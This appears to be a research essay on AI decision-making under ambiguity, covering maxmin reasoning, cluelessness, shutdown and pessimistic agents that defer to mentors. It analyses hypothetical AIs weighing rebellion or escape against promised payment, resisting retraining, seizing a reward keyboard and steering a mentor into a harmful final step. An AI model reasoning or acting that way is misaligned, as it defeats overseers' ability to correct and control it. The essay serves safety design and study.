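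Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, worries that this makes the principle trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove a catastrophic risk of unknown probability, but in real disputes precautions are expensive and bring risks of their own. Eliminating the worst cases associated with AI, for example, would also mean giving up large gains in health and wealth. A society that faced a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90 percent chance of happening.

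Many economists object instead that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow the rule. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases where nobody can assign any probabilities, but concedes that it may have force when the probabilities have known bounds. If a regulator knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, refusing every trade-off looks extreme. The concession matters for AI agents because their credal sets will often have such bounds.

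Sunstein doesn't think rationality requires or forbids the maxmin rule. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't cause very large losses. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and could at worst lose $10 million, a regulator should probably allow it, although the rule would ban it.

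These conditions don't always favour restraint. In the grid example with two models, waiting has a far worse worst case than intervening, and the loss from a needless blackout is only 50. Sunstein's test therefore supports cutting the power. When the backfiring model is included, the maxmin choice is to wait, but the loss from waiting could be 940 greater than the loss from intervening. The test then no longer gives a clear answer, and Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases require judgement rather than a simple rule.

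His earlier *Maximin* (2020) lists four situations in which the rule is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify the precaution, because the disaster is fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability. A precise agent would act in those cases too. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. He also warns that precautions can eliminate "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad.

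Gardiner deals with far-fetched dangers by counting only realistic ones. An AI agent would need a similar filter to decide which models belong in its set. But as Sunstein points out, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. A designer who keeps the threatening model but leaves out the backfiring one because it seems too unlikely has made the kind of estimate that the worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

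### When the agent's goals are bad

An AI whose goals conflict with its designers' could apply the same reasoning to whether to rebel. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill address this possibility in Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs. They suggest that developers also pay these AIs for cooperating. A misaligned AI would then have something to lose, and because it is risk-averse, a small payment could be enough to keep it from rebelling.

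In their main example, an AI with wealth w in dollars has utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, which would bring it practically unlimited resources, and a 50 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51 percent chance that humans will honour their promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperation has the higher expected utility if

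0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires a payment of about $394 in present value, or roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it.

At $800, the payment has a utility of 0.9997, almost as much as the whole universe. The AI's decision then depends almost entirely on whether payment or a successful rebellion is more likely. If the AI is also ambiguity-averse and follows the maxmin rule, it compares the lowest plausible probability of each. This can change its choice in either direction:

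- Suppose the chance of payment is 51 percent, and the AI's best guess is that a rebellion has a 55 percent chance of success. A precise AI rebels. If the AI thinks the chance of success could be as low as 20 percent, the maxmin rule makes it cooperate.
- Suppose instead that a rebellion has a 40 percent chance of success, and the AI's best guess is that it has a 70 percent chance of payment. A precise AI cooperates. If the AI thinks its developers might well shut it down first, so that the chance of payment could be as low as 30 percent, the maxmin rule makes it rebel.

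Developers would therefore want such an AI to be unsure about rebellion but confident about how it will be treated if it cooperates. Some of Forethought's suggestions could help with both. A long record of keeping promises would make the AI more certain of payment, and an AI that suspects an apparent opportunity to take over is a test would be less certain of success. These measures influence an AI that is only risk-averse by changing its best estimates, but to influence one that follows the maxmin rule, they have to raise the lowest plausible probability of payment.

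In the online discussion of Forethought's proposal, a critic argued that the developer is a continuing danger to the AI. Human error, institutional decay or a change in politics could wipe out the AI's wealth at any time, and over the years this risk might add up to more than the one-time risk of an escape attempt. Thornley replied that the AI cares mainly about its next $400. At $10 a day, it would have that money in 40 days, probably before anything went wrong, whereas a failed escape would threaten the money immediately.

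The reply assumes that the daily risk is low. If it is 0.1 percent, the AI has a 96 percent chance of lasting 40 days. If the AI can't rule out a daily risk of 5 percent, its lowest plausible chance of lasting that long is about 13 percent, and a maxmin agent might prefer to attempt an escape. Another critic imagined an AI that knows other powerful AIs may be emerging elsewhere, and concluded that "sitting still is not a plan". Waiting is dangerous under at least one plausible model for both that AI and the one running the grid.

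Forethought considers a similar worry, that a risk-averse AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, the AI wants more blue paperclips and fewer red ones, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. Only a successful rebellion would prevent it, and attempting one reduces the chance to 10 percent. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20 percent, but the AI has a 51 percent chance of being paid. It could use the payment to make 394 blue paperclips, which would partly offset the damage. The chance of a catastrophe with no offset is then 9.8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it rebels. The AI cares almost as much about offsetting a catastrophe as about preventing one, so it cooperates.

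Ambiguity can reverse this result. Suppose the AI's best guesses are a 55 percent chance of payment and a 50 percent chance of successful rebellion. The probability of a catastrophe with no offset is then 9 percent if it cooperates and 10 percent if it rebels, so a precise AI cooperates. But if the chance of payment could be as low as 30 percent and the chance of successful rebellion as low as 40 percent, the worst-case probabilities are 14 percent for cooperating and 12 percent for rebelling. A maxmin AI therefore rebels, and would do so even if the payment were larger.

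Some kinds of ambiguity don't change whether an AI should cooperate. An AI might want to take over because human decisions make the long-run number of paperclips unpredictable. Forethought calculates that a payment worth 0.23 extra paperclips is enough to outweigh this motive. The result holds for any probability distribution of the unpredictable effects, as long as the distribution is the same in every outcome except successful takeover. Since cooperation is better under every such distribution, an AI following the maxmin rule should cooperate even if it has no idea which one is right.

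Good goals do not guarantee restraint either. The AI in Forethought's example would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought acknowledges that an equally risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of a future worse than extinction. An AI with precise credences can therefore also take drastic action to avoid the worst outcomes, if its utility function gives them enough weight.

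Training could also produce one attitude without the other. Forethought notes that an AI trained on gambles with stated odds might be cautious "at the roulette table" but not when considering rebellion, where the odds are unclear. As a remedy, it proposes paying AIs during ordinary reinforcement learning, with payments set so that higher reward also means higher expected utility. This doesn't require knowing the AI's probabilities, but it trains the AI to do well under the environment's true probabilities and gives it no particular reason to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown.

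### Possible repairs

One repair is to count only the harm an action does relative to a baseline. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent waited, waiting scores 0 under every model by definition. Cutting the power scores −50 under the benign model and +940 under the threatening one, so its worst score is −50 and a maxmin agent waits. It would still wait if a needless blackout scored −1 instead of −50, however terrible the threat. It would therefore refuse even the cheap insurance that Sunstein thinks everyone should buy.

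The choice of baseline also matters. If the agent compares outcomes with the state of the grid before the strange readings, waiting scores −1,000 under the threatening model, and the agent again cuts the power. For a system that is already in charge, waiting could mean either leaving its last instructions in force or ceasing to send instructions, and these could have very different consequences.

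A less restrictive repair is to limit worst-case reasoning to the effects of the agent's own actions, and to use a best guess for dangers from outside. With a best guess of 1 percent for the threat, the agent waits. At 10 percent, it cuts the power only if it is confident that the blackout won't backfire. So it can still respond to likely dangers without reacting to every conceivable one. But outside dangers are hard to separate from the agent's own effects. If the grid fails because the agent in charge of it did nothing, the failure is arguably one of the agent's own effects.

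Forethought similarly suggests designing risk-averse AIs to follow instructions within constraints, not to maximize welfare. For such an AI, a catastrophe would be seriously disobeying or breaking a constraint, and the obvious way to avoid that is to obey. This works best if the constraints apply to each action separately. An AI that tried to minimize its violations over its whole lifetime might resist retraining for fear that it would become disobedient later.

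Designers could also try to ensure that the agent always has a safe option. In the grid example with two models, an option with a guaranteed payoff of −100 would not help, because the worst payoff from intervening is −60. A safe option helps only if its payoff is above −60 even when the threat is real.

Gathering information is a natural candidate. Sunstein observes that delay can make sense when more evidence may arrive, although it has drawbacks. Suppose a check lowers the payoff by 5 and reveals the true model in time to act on it. The check then yields −5 under the benign and backfiring models and −65 under the threatening one. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret always runs the check, because the payoff is never more than 5 below that of the best option. A maxmin agent runs the check if the backfiring model is in its set. Otherwise, it cuts the power immediately, because −60 is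 better than −65.

Handing control to a mentor can also be a safe option, provided the mentor would respond in time to a real threat. Forethought's payment has a similar purpose for a misaligned AI, but a maxmin AI would regard it as safe only if its developers kept their promise under every model it considered plausible.

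## Arguments from cases: paralysis, ties and attachment to the default

Maximality often leaves an agent without an answer, whereas the maxmin rule usually gives one, even if it is drastic. Suppose an agent that follows maximality must decide whether to install a software patch that will either help (worth 10) or do harm (worth −10). Leaving the software alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the patch helps, installing it has an expected value of 20p − 10. With a credence range of [0.3, 0.7], that value could be anywhere from −4 to +4, so maximality permits both options.

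As with the two levers, a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. If installing the patch also brought a guaranteed bonus of 1, its expected value would range from −3 to +5, and both options would still be permissible. The bonus would have to exceed 4 to make installing the only permissible option, whereas any bonus would be enough for an agent with a precise credence of 0.5.

Weak evidence does not settle the choice either. Suppose a test gives a result that is twice as likely if the patch helps as if it does harm. The credence range moves up to about [0.46, 0.82], and the expected value of installing runs from −0.8 to +6.5, so the agent is still undecided. It would remain undecided unless the result were more than 7/3 times as likely if the patch helps as if it does harm. The precise agent would act on any favourable evidence.

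A maxmin agent leaves the software alone, with or without the bonus, because the lowest expected value of installing is negative.

### What an undecided agent can do

An agent that cannot rank its options can keep to a default, choose at random, apply a secondary rule or ask someone.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Expected value at p = 0.5 | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
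| Install the patch | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Install it with a sure bonus of 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between leaving and installing | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay 1 to ask someone who is always right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pay 1 to ask someone who is right 70% of the time | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose two agents have identical beliefs and values but different defaults. One leaves software alone unless every distribution favours a change, and the other installs every update unless every distribution favours refusing. They make opposite choices about this patch and every patch like it, and each would turn down a sure bonus of 1 for departing from its default. Both are biased towards their default, although neither values it for its own sake. The second agent would keep installing patches even with a sure penalty of 3.9 for each one, when only credences above 0.695 still favour installing.

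Whoever sets the default decides what the agent does whenever it is undecided, and an agent with a wider credal set is undecided more often. Developers could use this by making "leave it to the operators" the default, but they would have to specify it carefully. If updates install themselves unless someone cancels them, keeping the old software requires cancelling the update, so it is a different default from doing nothing. If the default is whatever is currently in place, an agent that would never have installed an update will keep it once someone else has installed it.

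Choosing at random has a different drawback, which appears over a series of choices. Suppose the agent has the patch with the bonus. It may remove the patch and give up the bonus, since keeping both and giving up both are permissible. Later it may install the patch again without the bonus. Each step was permissible, but the agent is now worse off by 1 under every distribution in its set. This can happen by accident, or a trading partner could arrange it.

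A secondary rule avoids this by ranking the options that maximality leaves open. The simplest such rule uses the midpoint of the credence range. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, objects that an agent with the range [10%, 80%] would then bet exactly as if its credence were 45%. He argues that evidence too thin to justify a precise credence is also too thin to justify such precise betting odds. A second objection, about safety, is that the midpoint rule removes whatever protection the imprecision gave. The agent who faced Pascal's mugger with a range of [0, 10⁻⁶] would act on a credence of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and hand over its money.

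In the table, asking someone who is always right beats both installing the software and leaving it alone under every distribution, so maximality requires asking. But asking someone who is right 70 percent of the time could be worse than leaving the software alone, so it is another option the agent can't rank. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the person must be right more than 80 percent of the time for maximality to require asking. The agent with a precise credence of 0.5 would ask anyone who is right more than 60 percent of the time. Imprecision therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will consult fallible overseers, unless its designers make consulting them the default.

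### When every worst case is equally bad

The maxmin rule can also fail to give an answer when every option has the same lower expectation. Suppose the agent cannot rule out a hidden fault that will destroy the whole system whatever the agent does, a loss of 1,000. Installing the patch, leaving the software alone and asking for advice then all have a lower expectation of −1,000, and the maxmin agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between these options and switching off the alarms, provided that this can't lead to anything worse than −1,000. Under this rule, the agent therefore has no reason to be careful, even though its choice could matter if there is no such fault.

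A tie is easier to break than incomparability. If the bonus of 1 would survive the disaster, installing the patch scores −999, so the maxmin agent installs it for this trivial benefit, even though the patch might do serious harm if there is no hidden fault. If the disaster would wipe out the bonus too, the tie remains.

The tie arises because at least one distribution in the set makes the disaster certain. If the agent instead gives the fault a probability of at most 10 percent, whatever the agent does, the lower expectation is −100 for leaving the software alone and −103.6 for installing the patch. The agent then leaves the software alone, as it did before it considered the fault. Designers could also add a rule against any option that is worse than some alternative under some models and better than it under none. This would exclude switching off the alarms if doing so never helps, but it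 would not settle whether to install the patch, which is better than leaving the software alone under some models and worse under others.

### Elga's bets

Elga's two bets show how an undecided agent can miss a $5 gain that taking both bets would guarantee. He imagines someone whose credence that it will rain tomorrow covers the range [10%, 80%]. She knows she will get the chance to take bet A and then immediately bet B, and will learn nothing about the weather in between.

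| Plan | Result if it rains | Result if it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Someone with a precise credence always accepts at least one of the two bets, because A is attractive at credences below 60 percent and B is attractive at credences above 40 percent. If the imprecise agent considers each bet separately, maximality permits her to refuse both, and maxmin requires her to. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities.

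The natural reply is that she should compare whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every distribution, so maximality rules out refusing both. Maxmin selects accepting both, because its lower expectation, $5, is the highest of the four plans.

Elga doesn't think this reply works. Suppose she has refused A and is now considering B. The possible gains and losses from B are the same as if nobody had offered her A, and money is all she cares about. He sees no reason why rationality should require her to accept B in one situation and not in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, he finds a bare rule against breaking them no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He acknowledges that some theorists disagree, arguing that people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better.

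His objection has more force against maximality than against maxmin. Once a maxmin agent holds A, accepting B guarantees it $5, while refusing B could leave it with an expected loss of $5. If it looks ahead, it can see that it will want to accept B, so it doesn't need to bind itself to a plan. Maximality permits an agent to accept A and then refuse B, so an agent that follows it needs to keep to the plan.

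Designers can, however, build an AI agent to keep to its plans, whether or not perfect rationality requires it. An agent that keeps a record of its choices could even accept an unexpected offer of B because it had earlier refused A. But it would then be taking a bet with an expected loss of up to $7.50 because of a refusal that no longer affects the payoffs, which is the behaviour that puzzles Elga.

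Elga also considers letting an agent's choices change its beliefs. After the agent refused A, its credence in rain would narrow to [60%, 80%], and it would want to accept B. He points out that, by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. This would be a serious defect in an AI agent, because its overseers could no longer treat its stated uncertainty as a guide to its evidence.

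### The debate over cluelessness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have had the most thorough debate about whether wide credal sets make action arbitrary. Hilary Greaves set out the problem in *Cluelessness*. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) illustrates it with two charities. Lewis is confident that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good in the short run than one to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. But both donations also have effects far into the future, and the unknown effects probably matter more than the known ones and are unlikely to cancel out.

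Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this problem with the maximality rule. If some plausible probability distributions favour one charity and some favour the other, the rule permits a donor to choose either. Mogensen argues that many of effective altruists' priorities are hard to reconcile with this rule, and that no compelling decision theory both fits concern for the long-term future and reflects the depth of our uncertainty.

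Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument in a 2025 series of posts on "unawareness", meaning that people imagine some possible outcomes only vaguely and others not at all. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates it in three premises. First, to justify preferring one action for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs grounds for thinking that an idealized version of herself would assign it a higher expected value. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds, and the actions are incomparable. Third, her understanding is always too coarse when the consequences extend across the cosmos. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

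One objection is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of the direction doesn't imply an exact balance, and that discovering any new consideration would upset such a balance. A second objection, which he attributes to Lewis, is that people's best guesses are at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of this for effects on such a scale, and that intuitions may reflect which possibilities happen to occur to people. The patch example shows why a slight advantage may not be enough, since a hunch is weak evidence and can't settle a choice when the credence range is wide.

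*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the worry to radical scepticism about the external world. If people could hold only beliefs they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would have almost none. DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by saying that his argument doesn't affect ordinary decisions. Actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary ways of filling in missing details, and for simpler problems it usually doesn't.

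That answer implies that paralysis depends on an agent's goals as well as its credal set. An AI that only has to keep a server running may be able to rank most of its options, while one meant to improve the whole future may be able to rank almost none. The second AI's goal would then give it no reason for either drastic action or restraint. DiGiovanni thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. An AI's designers would have to supply such values as a secondary rule.

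In August 2026, an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the three judges saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds. Two of the judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself, so the judges' reaction is weak evidence that the critiques failed.

The winning essay, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), argues that imprecise agents can rule out more options than maximality does. Maximality permits some options that are not best under any distribution in the set, such as the sure payoff of 2.35 in Troffaes's coin example. An agent could instead randomize, with an 80 percent chance of taking the option that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a 20 percent chance of taking the bet that pays 4 on tails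 and nothing on heads. This mixture has an expected payoff of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads, so it beats the sure 2.35 under every distribution. Thornley suggests that agents reject any option they can identify as not best under any distribution, and choose one that is uniquely best under some distribution.

Thornley's rule could make an AI agent less cautious. Suppose there is a second patch that helps exactly when the first one does harm, and that leaving the software alone now has a value of −1. Leaving it alone is not best under any distribution, since one patch or the other always has an expected value of at least 0. Maximality still permits it, but Thornley's rule would make the agent install one of the patches, either of which might have an expected value of −4. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, doubts that an option deserves much weight merely for being best under one distribution,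 since it may be terrible under others. Thornley conceded in the comments that a test he had proposed for identifying the inferior options "doesn't actually work to rule out actions".

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that a single dissenting distribution can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggests measuring how strongly the set favours an option by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the patch with a bonus of 1, this gives 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The measure reaches 1 at a bonus of 4, the same point at which maximality stops permitting the agent to leave the software alone. An agent could act on lower scores when it has to. Clifton replies that the edges of a credal set are usually too vague to yield such a number.

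A third approach, bracketing, is to set aside the effects that one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni proposed a version of it in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). An agent that used bracketing would not install a patch if it had no idea how the patch would affect security in the long run but knew that installing it would interrupt service for an hour. DiGiovanni still doubts that the best-motivated versions will give much guidance. A donation to fight malaria is probably good for some future people and bad for others, and bracketing doesn't make it any clearer how to add up those effects.

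### An argument for gaps in preference

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that a safe AI must be able to represent incomparability. They study an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must learn from her choices. The robot can take a new action, keep the status quo or defer to the human, who then approves the action or switches the robot off.

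Suppose first that the human has a single utility function. If she never makes mistakes and the robot is unsure what she wants, deferring is always optimal, because she will pick the better option. Deferring is never optimal if she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what she wants, because it can only add her errors. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that used a single best estimate of her utilities without any measure of uncertainty never deferred.

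Suppose a customer-service worker cares about two things that can conflict, the company's money and the customer's satisfaction, and finds an immediate refund and an inspection of the product incomparable. If she has to pick one, she may choose the refund on Monday and the inspection on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will interpret her inconsistent choices as error, although she is perfectly rational. If it is also certain of her utilities, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a flaw in current alignment training, which usually makes people choose one of two answers even when they find them incomparable.

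Their remedy is to let people report incomparability and to have the robot learn several utilities. They prove that, if the human is rational, no alternative then beats deferring on every utility. But this doesn't require the robot to defer. Suppose the status quo scores 9.1 on one utility and 8.88 on the other, and the new action scores 9.47 and 3.05. If the robot defers, the human keeps the status quo, because the new action isn't better on both. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the new action is taken. Neither result beats the other on both utilities, so the preferences alone don't forbid going ahead. The model protects the human by having an undecided robot take no action by default.

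The argument also supports something narrower than imprecise credences, because the gaps are in the human's preferences and the robot can learn about them with an ordinary precise prior. Benavoli and colleagues assume utilitarianism, expected utility maximization and Bayesian reasoning. Their robot's only goal is to satisfy one human's preferences, so the results do not cover a misaligned agent. They acknowledge that the guarantees can also fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world.

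The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. If obeying is worth 100 and each completed task is worth 10, a robot that could complete 11 more tasks by staying on will disobey. Giving obedience infinite value would prevent this, but every obedient option would then be infinitely valuable, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot compares options by obedience first and considers its tasks only to break ties. Such a robot can rank any two options, so their answer doesn't depend on incomparability.

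Strict priorities can also cause paralysis. If "do not kill" came before everything else, a robot might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown instruction largely avoids this problem because it is clear and its consequences are manageable, provided something can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot is switched off.

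## Proofs about agents that assume the worst plausible model and defer to a mentor

An agent that can hand a decision to someone trustworthy has an alternative to doing nothing or taking a risk. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design such an agent and prove that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor, and that with high probability it never causes certain kinds of new event before the mentor does.

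The agent's environment never resets, and the agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. It has a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. It gives each model a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. The proofs assume that the true environment is on the list.

### How the agent picks its worst case

A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by their current probabilities, which are precise, and adds them to a new set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses a policy by applying the maxmin rule to that set.

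Suppose the agent has four models and can either keep to a routine or try a shortcut.

| Model | Probability | Value of the routine | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.7 |

If β is 0.8, the set contains A and B, and the agent takes the shortcut, whose worst value is 0.8. An ordinary Bayesian agent would do the same, because the shortcut is worth 0.79 on average and the routine 0.58. If β is 0.95, the set also contains C, and the agent keeps to the routine. If β is 0.99, all four models are in the set and both options have a worst value of 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets the mentor choose in such a tie.

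### When the agent asks the mentor

The agent also keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following, and learns which is right by watching the mentor act. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is exactly 0.

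For example, suppose the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. The agent asks with a probability of 20 percent if the sampled mentor would achieve 0.9, and 2.5 percent if the mentor would achieve 0.55.

Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the agent's plausible set eventually agree with the true environment about the results of what the agent actually does, because models that keep predicting wrongly lose probability. The agent's worst-case estimate for familiar behaviour therefore approaches the true value. Its expected reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The models can still disagree about things nobody has tried, so the agent stays pessimistic about those.

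The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

These results concern the limit and do not establish how long the agent takes to get there. They also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the position the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent could ruin its prospects and still pass this test, because the mentor could do no better from there. They instead require their algorithm to match a mentor who starts from the same initial state. They prove that its average shortfall and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, even when some mistakes are irreparable.

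Their agent recognizes danger by how little a situation resembles earlier ones, so it needs a reliable measure of similarity. It doesn't use a credal set. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers and a million steps, and ignoring constants, the bound is above 500,000. An earlier model, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), measures only safety, by multiplying together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. For example, a 99.9 percent chance per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

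### Unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of possible histories, each ending in an action. The event happens when the latest action completes one of those histories. Examples are "someone has just pressed the red button" and "the latest action has made everyone's death likely". An event is unprecedented if it has never happened before. The designers need only an upper bound on the computation it takes to recognize the events they fear, so they don't have to define those events.

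The safety theorem covers any event within that limit. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens during the agent's whole life.

For each event, the proof uses a "doom model" that matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then the two models make identical predictions, so the doom model's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the doom model in the plausible set, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will then do something with a positive worst-case value or, if there is no such option, ask the mentor.

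If w is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) ÷ (c × w). Suppose w is 1 percent and the doom model is a thousandth as probable as the true one. To keep the chance of failure below 1 percent, β has to be within one ten-millionth of 1. Letting the mentor act alone first helps, because the true model gains probability before the agent starts. If w rises to 50 percent, β only has to be within five millionths of 1.

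The theorem also answers part of the worry that planning for the worst favours drastic action. The maxmin agent running the power grid had only two models, and it blacked out a city because the blackout didn't backfire in either one. If nobody has ever cut the power, a high enough β ensures that the set includes a model in which cutting it backfires. Rewards can't go below zero, so waiting can't look worse than the blackout does in that model. If waiting might be equally disastrous, the mentor decides. A threat can still push the agent into a drastic action that has a precedent, such as cutting the power if the mentor once did so during a drill.

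One gap in the protection is that the theorem covers an event only at the moment an action completes it. The event "this action will probably kill everyone within ten years" is different from the deaths. Recognizing it may take far more computation, so a β high enough to cover the deaths may be too low to cover the earlier event.

The other gap is that the agent can steer towards a situation the mentor would almost never have created, and leave the mentor to take an innocent last step. In the coin example, suppose an observer is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99 percent certain of a bias. When the agent is involved, the observer is sure to reach that point eventually. By the safety theorem, an agent with β very close to 1 is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the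 mentor probably makes it.

### The costs of pessimism

Cohen has acknowledged that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. It might keep deferring to the mentor. In theory the agent eventually stops deferring at any β below 1, but the proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument, which they don't regard as conclusive, that less pessimism might be enough to prevent some disasters. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards into a keyboard. One model predicts that reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and another that it depends on which keys are pressed. A Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from doing so, because the first model predicts low reward when the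 operator is unhappy. The set only has to include that quite ordinary model, which probably requires a much lower β than including a doom model for every catastrophe.

They are also hopeful that the agent would do much better than a human mentor. A 99 percent pessimistic agent can act on any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99 percent likely to be real, and they suspect that people overlook many such patterns. This is their main reason for preferring the pessimistic agent to one that only imitates the mentor. But *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) also develops a pessimistic imitator, which could serve as a base policy.

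Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a version that engineers might train. An "Adversary" learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside this world-model. If every lie in the data led to punishment, the Adversary can learn a model that punishes even lies no human would notice. The agent can try such lies in training and learn to avoid them.

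Cohen accepts that an agent can't act if the Adversary has a plausible story about how every action ends badly. It would help to have more data showing that some actions are harmless, and to favour simple models, since the more far-fetched stories require complicated models. Cohen also suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions. An agent could be pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie and neutral on whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This should make the agent more useful, but it requires designers to name the danger and collect examples of it, which the original theorem did not require. Cohen says an agent hampered by too much pessimism would at least fail gracefully. That is true of a chatbot that declines to answer, but less true of a system whose inaction can do harm.

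### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which appeared in April 2026, gets a similar guarantee from a single prior. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. The designers could get the same effect by compressing the true rewards into the top of the range the agent thinks possible. The name refers to how much an agent that is used to good rewards stands to lose from change.

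Suppose L is 999. A familiar routine is worth 0.8 for certain, and a new scheme will pay either 1 forever or −999 forever. If the bad outcome has probability q, the scheme is worth 1 − 1,000q, so the agent keeps to the routine whenever q is above 0.02 percent.

The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value, but two things make it hand over control:

- If the expected value of its best policy is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L at 999, this happens whenever even the best policy carries a 0.2 percent chance of −999 forever.
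- At random moments, which become rarer over time, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch. This lets the agent learn from the mentor's exploration without exploring dangerously itself.

There can be several mentors, and the agent is compared with the best of them. Ebtekar and Cohen count the steps at which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by at least ε, leaving out mentors that the agent almost never consults. They prove that, for any ε above zero, this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), where T is the total number of steps. Such steps are therefore a vanishing share of the total, so the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time. As in the earlier paper, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so Plaut and colleagues' objection applies here too.

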